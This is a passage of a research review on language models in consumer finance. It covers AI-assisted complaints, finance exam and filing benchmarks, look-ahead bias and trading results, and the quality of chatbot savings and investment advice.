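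After ChatGPT's release, firms granted relief in 49.3% of the AI-assisted complaints and 39.9% of the human-written ones. Relief could be money or another remedy, such as a corrected record or a modified loan. AI may not have caused the 9.4-percentage-point gap, because people who use chatbots may have different problems or be better at dealing with banks.

### Whether the writing caused the relief

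To separate the effect of AI from differences between people who use it and people who don't, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which are factors that change how likely someone is to use AI but affect the outcome only through that use. They chose two features of the complainant's zip code that predicted AI use: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. After accounting for the complaint's type and content and for local income and education, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

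The method fails if these neighbourhood features affect relief other than through AI use. The researchers found no significant link between either feature and relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, which is reassuring but can't exclude a link that began later. The interval also looks surprisingly narrow, since the two features predict AI use only loosely. Some of the precision probably comes from the mathematical form the researchers assumed. ChatGPT may also have led some people to complain who otherwise wouldn't have, and their cases could differ from the rest.

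Three experiments avoid these problems by keeping the facts of each complaint the same. Participants imagined that they handled complaints for a financial firm and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Each participant read some original complaints and some that ChatGPT had edited.

| Participants | Increase in rating from editing |
|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | 0.31 |
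| 303 people with experience in finance | 0.32 |
| 406 people with experience in finance, edited complaints no longer than the originals | 0.17 |

These increases are fairly large compared with the difference in a pilot study, where complaints that had won money from real firms scored only 0.53 points higher than ones that hadn't. The smaller effect in the third experiment suggests that some of the benefit comes from length, although that experiment also used different complaints. In Cong and colleagues' simulation, length was also among the strongest predictors of which loan requests gained most from rewriting.

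The experiments are good evidence that presentation alone can influence a decision. But the participants were not spending a firm's money, and they could not look up the customer's account to check the facts.

### Who uses the tools

AI use spread fastest at first in areas where more people speak a language other than English at home, but the differences between areas had mostly disappeared by 2024. Shin and colleagues also estimate that the people most likely to use AI would otherwise have been less likely to get relief, and they conclude that AI acts as an equaliser.

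Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer partial support in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They estimate that AI wrote or substantially modified about 18% of complaint text by August 2024, a higher figure partly because their method does not require near-certainty about each complaint. The share was 19.9% in areas with fewer graduates and 17.4% in areas with more. But it was 18.2% in highly urban areas and only 10.9% elsewhere, so rural complainants may have benefited less from AI. These comparisons are all between neighbourhoods, so the chatbot users in a less educated area could be its most educated residents.

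### Whether the help narrows gaps

Writing with AI is more likely to make decisions fairer for complaints than for loans. How well a customer writes is weak evidence of whether a bank charged the wrong fee, so a firm that grants relief for polished writing is making a mistake. If AI gives everyone polished writing, the facts of each complaint should matter more. In lending, the quality of the writing may help predict repayment, so losing that information could make lenders' predictions less accurate.

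The advantage of using AI in complaints may be temporary. Fewer than one in ten complainants in Shin and colleagues' data used it, and firms had had little time to adapt. The study doesn't show whether people who wrote without help became less likely to get relief. If firms have a limited budget for compensation, they could become stricter as complaints improve, much as the simulated lenders did.

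Firms may also begin to distrust polished complaints. On Freelancer.com, cover letters lost much of their value within a month, especially among experienced employers. Complaint handlers, like these employers, read many similar texts. Buck (2026), in *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, argues that AI helps people express genuine grievances but also produces long, authoritative-looking complaints with little evidence. Buck runs a firm in the UK advice industry, which has to answer such complaints. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes UK public bodies struggling with a similar "AI clog". If firms dismiss anything that looks AI-written, they will most harm people who need help with writing.

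Shin and colleagues suggest building writing assistance into the CFPB's complaint form, which would give everyone the same help. They also suggest that regulators check whether firms treat complaints with similar facts consistently, however well the complaints are written. A regulator could do this with an audit study, sending firms the same complaint in plain and polished versions.

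## How well language models analyse investments

A lender profits from any tool that ranks its applicants more accurately, but an investor competes with everyone else who has read the same news. A language model can therefore analyse a company well and still not help an investor decide whether to buy its shares. Models now pass finance exams easily and answer many hard questions about company filings, but the most careful tests have not found that they can beat the market.

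### Professional exams

The best-known exams for investment analysts are those of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme. Level I tests basic knowledge, Level II asks multiple-choice questions about case studies, and Level III adds written answers about managing portfolios. Level III was once the hard one for language models, but in mid-2025 *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (Shetty, Upadhayaya and colleagues) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.1% on a mock Level III exam, above an estimated pass mark of about 65%.

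*Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) is the newest test of all three CFA levels. Nine models answered 980 mock questions. This table shows the better result from two prompts.

| Model (version date) | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 64.4% | 48.3% | 54.5% | 44.4% |
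| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90.6% | 73.9% | 68.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 96.7% | 94.3% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (November 2025) | 97.6% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 92.0% |

The written scores are less certain, because o4-mini graded the answers and may give long ones higher scores. The best models did worst on ethics, getting roughly a fifth of the Level II ethics questions wrong. Training a model specially for finance doesn't seem to help with exams. In *RealFin* (2026), general models outscored finance-specific ones on CFA questions, including versions that left out a necessary condition.

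### Company documents

Exam questions supply the relevant facts that an analyst would have to find. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) gives models a calculator, share prices and tools for searching the web and US company filings. One question asks whether the health insurer Centene came closer to owing its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. An answer scores zero if it gets an essential fact wrong, but can otherwise earn partial credit.

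On October 29, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%, compared with 58.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The best model gave a completely correct answer only about half the time (Vals AI reports both 50.9% and 55.8%). The highest score by any model was 84.8% on analysing earnings, 52.0% on comparing the valuations of similar companies, and 34.5% on building financial models. The harder tasks require combining several documents and adjusting the figures to make them comparable.

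Finding information is a large part of the difficulty of analysing investments. The University of St.Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind when searching* describes a test on 480 annual reports in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, answered 91.6% of questions correctly. *FrontierFinance* (2026), which tests models on longer investment research, found that the tools around a model affected its performance as much as the model did. An investment firm might therefore gain as much from better search tools as from a better model.

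Professional analysts still wrote better full reports than AI research agents in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (April 2026). On a four-point scale, one firm's analysts scored 3.73 for depth. The best AI research agent, Google's Gemini, scored 2.31 overall, though it explained its assumptions better than the analysts did.

### When a forecast is a memory

Researchers usually test a forecasting method on past data, which is risky with a language model. Suppose that in 2026 a researcher gives a model the news up to December 2020 and asks which shares will rise in 2021. The model's training data includes articles from 2022 about the previous year's winners, so its answer may come from those articles rather than from the news it was given. This problem, called look-ahead bias, makes a method look more profitable than it would have been at the time.

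*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this memory by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relationship). For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25 and not statistically significant.

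A careless test can also let trades use news that hasn't been published yet. If a company reports good earnings at 4:05 p.m., five minutes after the market closes, a test that matches news to prices by date lets the trader buy at the 4:00 p.m. price. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a stock after good company news and betting against it after bad news. With news matched to prices by date, the rule earned 32 basis points per trade in 2026. When trades had to wait for the next market opening after publication, it lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

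Researchers mainly guard against look-ahead bias by hiding the companies' identities, testing only on periods after the training cutoff, or trading live. They can also train a model only on text written before the test period, as in *DatedGPT* (2026). In that paper, look-ahead bias raised a headline-based strategy's Sharpe ratio (its return above cash divided by its volatility) from 3.20 to 3.65, so most of the apparent performance did not come from the model having seen the future.

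Hiding names conceals a company's identity well. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), ten models tried to identify disguised Chinese stocks, and the best model's five guesses included the right stock only 10.2% of the time. But hiding details does not always remove a model's advantage on old data. In *MemTrial* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini divided money among types of asset without seeing the dates. It beat an equal split by 0.13 percentage points per month before its training cutoff and trailed it by 0.10 points per month afterwards. Market conditions may also have changed between the two periods, so memory need not explain the whole difference.

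### Profits under stricter tests

One prominent claim was that language models predict the direction of company earnings better than human analysts. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) failed to replicate it. GPT's earnings forecasts got the direction right 49.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss, compared with 71.1% for analysts. The two studies used different samples and prompts, so look-ahead bias is only one possible reason their results differ.

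Wang provides the most thorough test of stock trading. Six models traded 56 large US stocks. They made decisions every fifth trading day and saw only news published by then. The next table shows their average returns when names and dates were hidden. The trend-following rule, which uses no language model, buys stocks based on moving averages of their prices.

| | 2020 crash and rebound | 2022 fall | January–November 2026 rise |
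|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, lowest to highest | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| S&P 500 fund | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |

The models look skilful in 2022, but they mostly lost less because they held a lot of cash. To separate skill from such choices, Wang fitted this regression to each run's daily returns:

return above cash = α + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error.

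The b terms measure how closely the portfolio followed the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. An investor can get these exposures cheaply without a language model. The remaining return, α (alpha), is what the choice of stocks added. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, but this alone is weak evidence against a gain, because a single run would need an alpha of about 14% a year to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, which almost rules out a useful gain.

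The models' trades also did about as well as trades in randomly chosen stocks from the same sector. The five models that traded regularly all favoured stocks with good news, but that news had almost no relationship with the next week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, their returns fell by 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

These were small and mid-size models choosing among some of the most closely studied companies in the world. A stronger model, or one trading less-followed stocks, might do better. Some evidence also suggests that models can extract a little information from headlines. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) found that headlines Llama 3.3 70B judged to be good still predicted higher returns the next day in data from after the model's cutoff. Wang found a much weaker signal using GPT-5.6 Luna's reading of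 headlines. A trader following it would have had to replace 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day, and trading costs of 2.7 basis points on each purchase and sale would have eliminated the gain.

A test after the cutoff can still mislead if it covers one unusual period. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) describes a study by Steven Edwards in which a model picked stocks while playing 100 different kinds of investor. The combined portfolio returned 29.5% a year, with a significant alpha of 9.65%. QuantPedia attributes this to the model's preference for large technology stocks, which soared during the AI boom. Returns on the Chinese benchmark varied widely between models. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 85.3% from the start of 2024 to April 2026, while the index gained 36.9% and a Kimi model lost 24.2%. According to Wang,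 most of the models' returns on that benchmark came from market and style exposure.

Live trading rules out look-ahead bias, and the results so far are poor. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two groups of agents trading cryptocurrency. The first group traded users' real money through 3,505 accounts for 21 days. The second traded mostly simulated money at live prices from June to August 2026. Neither group showed an ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall, and the second lost money and did worse than comparable retail traders.

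Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their system's simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules, so the return isn't evidence that the system's language models can pick stocks.

### Copying the analyst

Investment firms often give models reports that already contain someone's opinion. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested how much that opinion affects the model's own view, using 8,868 analyst reports that each opened with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating. Analysts were bullish in 72% of the reports and bearish in 0.3%. The study gave 19 models the reports in full, without the opening rating, or with a false rating, and asked for each model's own view.

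| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating removed | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Follows a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |

High agreement without the rating is unsurprising, since the rest of the report argues for the analyst's conclusion. The false ratings are better evidence of copying. Without a rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only about 13% of reports, so it could have matched a false rating by chance at most that often. It matched the false rating 33.5% of the time, even though the other 4,000 or so words and symbols in the report supported a different view.

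Copying analysts' ratings did little damage to GPT-5's accuracy, which was already low. Hu and Zhao compared each rating with the stock's later performance, classing 30% of outcomes as bullish, 30% as bearish and 40% as neutral. GPT-5 was right 33.0% of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it, while the analysts were right 33.1% of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%. Removing every sentence with strongly opinionated words raised the best model's score to 37.7%, which is higher than the analysts' score but still below 40%.

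### Human biases in larger models

Models also have biases that don't come from the prompt. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 16 questions that psychologists had used to study people, repeating each question 100 times. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as judging probabilities.

In one preference question, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most people take the certain $500. The person then imagines receiving $2,000 and choosing between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most people now gamble. Both questions offer the same final amounts ($1,500 for certain, or an equal chance of $1,000 and $2,000), so the decision changed because the outcome was described as a loss.

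| Model | Preference questions answered mostly as people do (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models were more rational about beliefs but less rational about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered only five of the belief questions correctly, and the older Claude 2 gave human-like answers to just one preference question. The researchers suggest, without having tested it, that larger models learn statistics better from their training data, while training on human feedback teaches them human preferences.

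Telling a model to think as a rational investor who maximises expected utility (the standard economic theory of choice under risk) raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs. On the three questions used to test more detailed prompts, a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no improvement, and a summary of common human biases, with an instruction to avoid them, cut the share of rational answers by about 29 points. Bowen and colleagues similarly found that a short instruction reduced racial gaps in mortgage recommendations more than a legalistic one.

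All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not have lasted. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, put questions from an international survey to models including o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which reason before answering. The models mostly valued a gamble at its average payout, ignoring the risk. This is consistent but would be poor guidance for an investor who can't afford a large loss.

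### When many investors use similar models

Investors whose models favour the same investments may buy and sell them at the same time. The evidence that models share preferences is fairly consistent. In Edwards's study, 25 of the 100 invented investors produced 88% of the full group's selection, and the group's choices overlapped by 92% with those from a plain prompt. *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, by Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), also found that several models favoured large companies, recent winners and firms with heavy media coverage. These findings don't show a preference for domestic companies, because testing for one would require offering the models comparable foreign companies.

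If many people invested this way, smaller and less familiar companies could be at a disadvantage because fewer people would consider their shares. Users would also hold less diversified portfolios than they might expect from a personal recommendation. These consequences are plausible, but the studies did not measure effects on share prices or on companies' ability to raise money.

If language models managed enough real money, selling at the same time could deepen a crash and hurt investors who don't use them. In Wang's replay of 2020, the models had an average of 69% of their money in stocks at the market's February peak and 14% at its March low. By the end of June, after most of the recovery, they had returned only to 42%. The replay used historical prices, so the models' sales could not push them down further.

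Instructions can change how much models invest. A rule to keep 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain cut the share of money GPT-5.6 Luna put in stocks by 30 percentage points. Such rules had much less effect on which stocks the models picked. Investment firms could therefore reduce the risk of everyone selling at once by setting different rules, but their clients could still end up owning many of the same companies.

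Wide use could also make a model unprofitable, even if it passed every historical test. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* notes that prices adjust as investors adopt AI, which may weaken the patterns a system learned to exploit.

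## How good chatbot advice on saving and investing is

A household can manage its money well without beating the market, by spending less than it earns in good years, keeping some cash for bad ones and putting long-term savings into cheap, diversified funds. Newer chatbots mostly recommend this. They are worse at adjusting the advice when someone's circumstances change, and they often omit details of tax and pension rules or get them wrong.

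### From a question to a lifetime of advice

One answer from a chatbot doesn't show where its advice would lead, because what a person saves this year changes what they need to ask next year. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore simulated whole lives. (The figures below are from their March 2026 draft. The August version by Choukhmane and colleagues, a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the same main findings.)

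The researchers first asked about 1,000 US adults to write three prompts for a chatbot. One described the person's finances, one asked how much to spend over the coming year, and one asked how to divide savings between shares and safer options. The researchers kept the 952 responses that seemed authentic and specific enough. Most were brief. Descriptions of finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% mentioned a dollar amount.

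The simulation follows 1,000 invented people from age 22, when they have no savings, to 89. Each year, a program picks prompts written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces any personal figures with those of the simulated person. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, then converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending and for four kinds of asset: bonds, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency. The simulation randomly draws the person's next salary, any job loss and the investment returns, using odds based on US data. GPT-5.2 has no memory of its answers from earlier years.

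In one example, a 22-year-old earning $29,480 wanted to invest safely for "slow gain". GPT-5.2 recommended saving 15–30% of income and building an emergency fund of $1,000 at first and eventually three to six months of essential expenses. For investing, it recommended a fund that tracks the whole stock market or a target-date fund, which moves from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. GPT-5 Mini used the midpoint of the savings range, 22.5%, or $6,633, and put $1,000 in bonds and $5,633 in diversified shares. A year later, the savings had grown to $7,267.

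Converting the advice into numbers is a weak point of the method. By GPT-5.2's estimates, three months of essential expenses would cost this person roughly $4,000 or more. Someone who followed the text closely might have put most of the first year's savings into the emergency fund rather than shares.

### What life cycle theory recommends

The researchers compared the advice with the best choices in a life cycle model, given the same random salaries, job losses and returns. The model assumes that an extra $1,000 matters more to someone who is spending little than to someone who is spending a lot. Steady spending is therefore better than a lavish year followed by a lean one. In mathematical terms, the person chooses spending c in each year t to maximise the expected value of

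Σ β^t × c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ).

The number γ (gamma) measures how much the person dislikes risk, and β (beta) measures patience. If β is 0.96, satisfaction a year from now counts 4% less than satisfaction today.

The theory also explains why the equity share, the fraction of savings held in shares, should fall with age. Future pay is usually steadier than share prices, so it works a little like a bond. For example, a 30-year-old with $100,000 in savings and $900,000 of expected future pay could put all the savings in shares, and only 10% of total wealth would depend on the stock market. A 60-year-old who did the same with $900,000 in savings and $100,000 of expected future pay would have 90% of total wealth at risk.

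### What the advice gets right

Following GPT-5.2 would bring most respondents closer to what the theory recommends.

| | Respondents' actual finances | After following GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own shares | about two-thirds | over 99% |
| Average equity share among those who own shares | about 40% | 20 to 30 percentage points higher |
| Equity share as people age | flat or rising | falls after 45 |
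| Have less than $10,000 in savings | over 20% in every age group | almost nobody over 30 |

Most of the recommended shares were in diversified funds. By retirement, about 40% of the simulated people owned some individual shares and 75% owned some gold, cryptocurrency or similar assets, but these holdings averaged only 2–3% of savings. GPT-5.2 also raised useful subjects that people hadn't asked about. It discussed emergency funds or other ready cash in 83% of its answers, though only 6% of respondents had mentioned them. Gemini 3 Flash gave similar advice.

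The comparison is somewhat biased in the chatbot's favor. The simulated people always follow its advice from age 22 and can't get into debt. The respondents may have had debts, children or long illnesses, and nobody knows how many of them would act on the advice.

GPT-5.2 recommends fewer shares to young adults than the life cycle model does, because it has them build an emergency fund first. This difference is easy to defend. Some versions of life cycle theory also recommend fewer shares early in life, because pay and share prices can fall together.

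### Following one worker through a job loss

The advice works much less well when someone loses a job. Suppose a worker takes home $60,000 a year, spends $45,000 and has $150,000 in savings. These amounts are invented, but the changes that follow are typical of the simulation. The worker loses the job, and income for the year falls to about $30,000.

A worker who follows GPT-5.2's advice also cuts spending by about half, to roughly $22,500. That is less than the remaining income, so the worker would still be saving while unemployed. In the life cycle model, the worker would still spend close to $45,000 and take about $15,000 from savings, since paying for a year like this is one of the main reasons to save.

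A likely cause is that GPT-5.2 often sets spending as a percentage of income. If it recommends spending 75% of income, halving the income also halves the spending. Missing information may also contribute. The simulation updates only the facts that the original respondent included, so if the prompt doesn't mention savings, GPT-5.2 can't suggest using them.

Some caution after a job loss is reasonable, because a real worker can't be sure how long unemployment will last, while the life cycle model assumes known odds of finding another job. But a worker who cuts spending in half could miss rent payments despite having $150,000 in an account.

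### Retirement and rebalancing

GPT-5.2 relies heavily on simple rules. Multiples of 10% made up 31% of the savings rates it recommended, and multiples of $5,000 made up 34% of the dollar amounts. Round numbers are easy to remember, and saving 20% instead of 19% does little harm.

Many financial advisers recommend the 4% rule, under which retirees withdraw no more than about 4% of their savings a year so that the money lasts. According to the paper's text, over 85% of GPT-5.2's recommended withdrawals stayed within this limit, while a chart in the paper shows 98%. In the life cycle model, almost nobody withdrew so little. The simulated people had saved over $1 million by 65, and the rule lets someone with $1 million withdraw $40,000 a year. Investment returns could replace much of that, so many people would die with a large part of their savings unspent.

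The researchers also calculated that GPT-5.2's advice would be best for someone with a β of 1.044, meaning a person who cares 4.4% more about satisfaction next year than about satisfaction now. Such a person would care more than five times as much about satisfaction in 40 years as about satisfaction now. Wanting to leave an inheritance could justify saving this much, but almost no respondents mentioned it. The researchers suggest that the advice may instead compensate for people's tendency to save too little.

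The life cycle model probably makes the 4% rule look worse than it is. In the model, nobody lives past 89, and the best choice doesn't depend on a person's health. A real retiree might sensibly hold money back for a longer life or years in a care home.

Another weakness is that the advice rarely leads people to rebalance. If someone has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20%, the equity share of the portfolio drifts from 60% to about 64%. Returning to 60% means selling $4,800 of shares and buying bonds. The researchers compared actual changes in the equity share with the changes that drift alone would cause and found a slope of 1.01, so people following GPT-5.2 did almost nothing to offset the drift. The slope was about zero in the life cycle model and 0.5 among real households in an earlier study.

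GPT-5.2 probably missed this because it mostly advised people on where to put new savings rather than what to do with their existing savings. The omission would be harmless for people who use target-date funds, which rebalance automatically. About 17% of the answers mentioned these funds, but they aren't among the four kinds of asset in the simulation.

### What a more detailed prompt repairs

The researchers then replaced people's own prompts with a structured one. It included the person's age, income, job history and account balances; assumptions about returns, taxes and Social Security; and a request for advice that met the standard of a trained professional.

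| | People's own prompts | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Savings rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 15% |
| Retirement withdrawals of 4% or less (chart figures) | 98% | 9% |
| Fall in spending after a job loss | about 50% | smaller, with a faster recovery |
| Patience implied by the advice (β) | 1.044 | 0.99 |
| Drift in the equity share left uncorrected (slope) | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The structured prompt fixed most of the problem with retirement spending and part of the problem with job loss, but did nothing for rebalancing. GPT-5.2 could therefore give better advice than most people got from it. The prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which changes helped. An ordinary user can probably provide a list of account balances more easily than assumptions about investment returns.

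Chatbots could also ask for the missing facts. The simulation allowed only one message and one reply each year, but a real user can continue the conversation. The researchers also set GPT-5.2 to a low level of reasoning to save time and money, so the results may understate what it can do. How much a person gets from a chatbot still depends on how they ask, which is partly why the advice differed between groups.

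### When the client's attitude to risk decides almost everything

A model may have all the relevant facts and use few of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested this with 1,000 invented clients, whose details included age, income, savings, investment timeline and attitude to risk. They varied these details almost independently to separate the effect of age, for example, from that of income. Four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4) built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 investment products.

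The researchers then trained a simpler program to predict each model's recommendations from the client's details. If the predictions are accurate, the program shows which details the model's choices depended on. Each detail j receives a share s of the total importance, and the researchers measured concentration as

FC = Σ s(j)².

FC would be 0.1 if ten details were equally important and 1 if one detail had all the importance. For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, FC was 0.78, roughly the value expected if one detail had 88% of the importance. The simpler program explained 88% of the variation in these recommendations, so it approximated GPT-4o's behaviour well.

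The client's own description of their risk tolerance influenced the advice most. In most of the models, it accounted for 57% to 88% of the total importance of the client's details. The models recommended shares to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative, while income made very little difference. GPT-5.4 used the other details more than GPT-4o did.

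Using more details did not make GPT-5.4's portfolios more individual. Ross and Lo measured how much any two clients' portfolios overlapped, from 0 (no products in common) to 1 (identical portfolios). The average was 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 had to search the web first, its overlap rose by another 0.07, perhaps because its searches led it to the same popular products for everyone. Web search made all four models spread the money more widely. It also reduced GPT-4o's reliance on a few details when recommending cash, but slightly increased it for shares.

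Relying on attitude to risk can be reasonable. In the standard life cycle model, how much a person dislikes risk strongly affects the best equity share, while doubling both their pay and savings leaves it unchanged. Ignoring income may therefore do little harm. Ignoring when the client needs the money is more serious, because someone with an aggressive attitude who plans to buy a house next year could lose the deposit if the market fell. Ross and Lo claim only that a client's portfolio should not depend almost entirely on one answer, not that they know the right portfolio for each client.

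These results are compatible with the age pattern Choukhmane and colleagues found. Only 43% of their respondents mentioned risk, so GPT-5.2 often had to rely on other information, such as age.

### Compared with professional advisers

Human advisers also don't always adapt their advice well to their clients. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did and responded less to differences between clients. But the advisers tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, especially when recommending riskier portfolios.

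If invested as the most cautious model recommended, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average adviser's recommendations. The extra caution did little to reduce long-term volatility. The gap is about one percentage point of return a year, and a typical adviser's 1% annual fee would almost close it, leaving the client with £190,300.

The models varied widely around this average. Some newer ones recommended more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers' overall mix of portfolios. Matching the overall mix does not prove that the advice is good, because a model could recommend the right number of risky portfolios but to the wrong clients.

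### Older chatbots against one global fund

In an earlier test, *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann judged chatbot advice much more harshly. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000 for an imagined investor who was 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take few, some or many risks. They tested each of the 27 combinations of chatbot, age and attitude to risk ten times, for 270 prompts. The answers date from around mid-2023, several generations before GPT-5.2.

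The chatbots' portfolios were riskier than the benchmark on all five measures used: they had a larger share in US companies, were more concentrated in particular industries, followed recent trends more closely, had a larger share in actively managed investments, and had higher annual fees. Prompts designed to reduce the bias helped only partly.

The benchmark was the Vanguard Total World Stock fund, which charges 0.07% a year and tracks an index of companies from around the world instead of picking shares. Almost any other portfolio would look more concentrated, more actively managed or more expensive, so the test was very hard to pass.

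The five measures also leave out how much of a saver's money is in shares, which for many savers is the most important risk. A cautious 50-year-old might put half the $10,000 in a savings account and half in a fund of US companies. If share prices everywhere fell by 40%, this person would lose $2,000, while someone with everything in the global fund would lose $4,000. The study would still count the US fund as a concentration risk.

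Winder and colleagues also compared returns, but only over the 18 months from July 2023. They counted savings accounts and other investments without a market price as earning nothing, though these made up only 7% of the total.

The study detects problems that the life cycle simulation can't. Choukhmane and colleagues grouped diversified share funds together, so a chatbot that recommended an expensive fund of US companies could score as well in their test as one that recommended a cheap global fund. In 2026, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan found a preference for large, well-known companies, which suggests that newer models still concentrate investments to some extent.

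### Where the 57% error rate comes from

News reports in September 2026, including Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), publicised a high chatbot error rate from Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026). Saturn is a UK company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. In July, it was promoting a new system to help those firms give advice more cheaply, according to Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026). Saturn therefore gains if people distrust general chatbots, so the way it marked the answers deserves a close look.

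Saturn asked 18 models the same 121 questions, five times each, and collected more than 10,000 answers. The models included free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and the questions covered subjects such as pensions, inheritance tax, mortgages and student loans. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports the main results, which exclude one model that its developer had retired.

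| | Answers marked wrong |
|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Easiest questions (general knowledge, no calculation) | 46% |
| Hard questions (several tax rules and exact figures) | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, the best model | 39% |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (max), the best free model | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, the worst free model | 82% |

An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. Under this standard, a model can give fairly good answers and still have a high error rate. If a question requires eight items and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, it gets all eight right 0.9^8 = 43% of the time, which happens to be the average pass rate in Saturn's test. A marker who gave credit for each item would score the same answers at 90% on average.

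The types of failure support this reading. Randall reports that 18.4% of the failures left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together, these incomplete answers make up more than half of the failures and about 32% of all answers. Invented rules caused 6.1% of the failures, or about one in 29 of all answers, and outdated rules caused 2.3% of the failures.

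An omission can still be expensive if it concerns a tax limit or a deadline, and a user may not notice it. Some false answers were also serious: Claude Haiku 4.5 made a pension tax error that could have cost a saver £17,500, and a model made up a rule that graduates can stop repaying their student loans if they move abroad. Both examples come from شبلي (2026), *غالبية الاستشارات المالية عبر الذكاء الاصطناعي «خاطئة»*, a Financial Times report published in Arabic.

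The consumer organisation Which? gave AI tools higher scores than Saturn did, partly because its marking was more generous and partly because it used different questions and models. It asked six tools 40 questions on money, law, health, consumer rights and travel, and its experts judged the answers on qualities such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%, according to TechRound. Neither test shows whether human advisers would do better, because advisers did not answer the same questions under the same rules.

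### Marking one answer in different ways

GPT-5.2's advice to the 22-year-old shows why these tests give different results. The advice is mostly good by the standards of life cycle theory, because it recommends regular saving, an emergency fund and a diversified fund. Winder and colleagues' method would penalise it if the saver chose a fund of US companies, even one with very low fees. It could fail under Saturn's rules for leaving out the annual limit on contributions to a Roth IRA, a retirement account that it recommended. Choukhmane and colleagues also capped the answers at 200 words, which leaves little room for every rule and warning.

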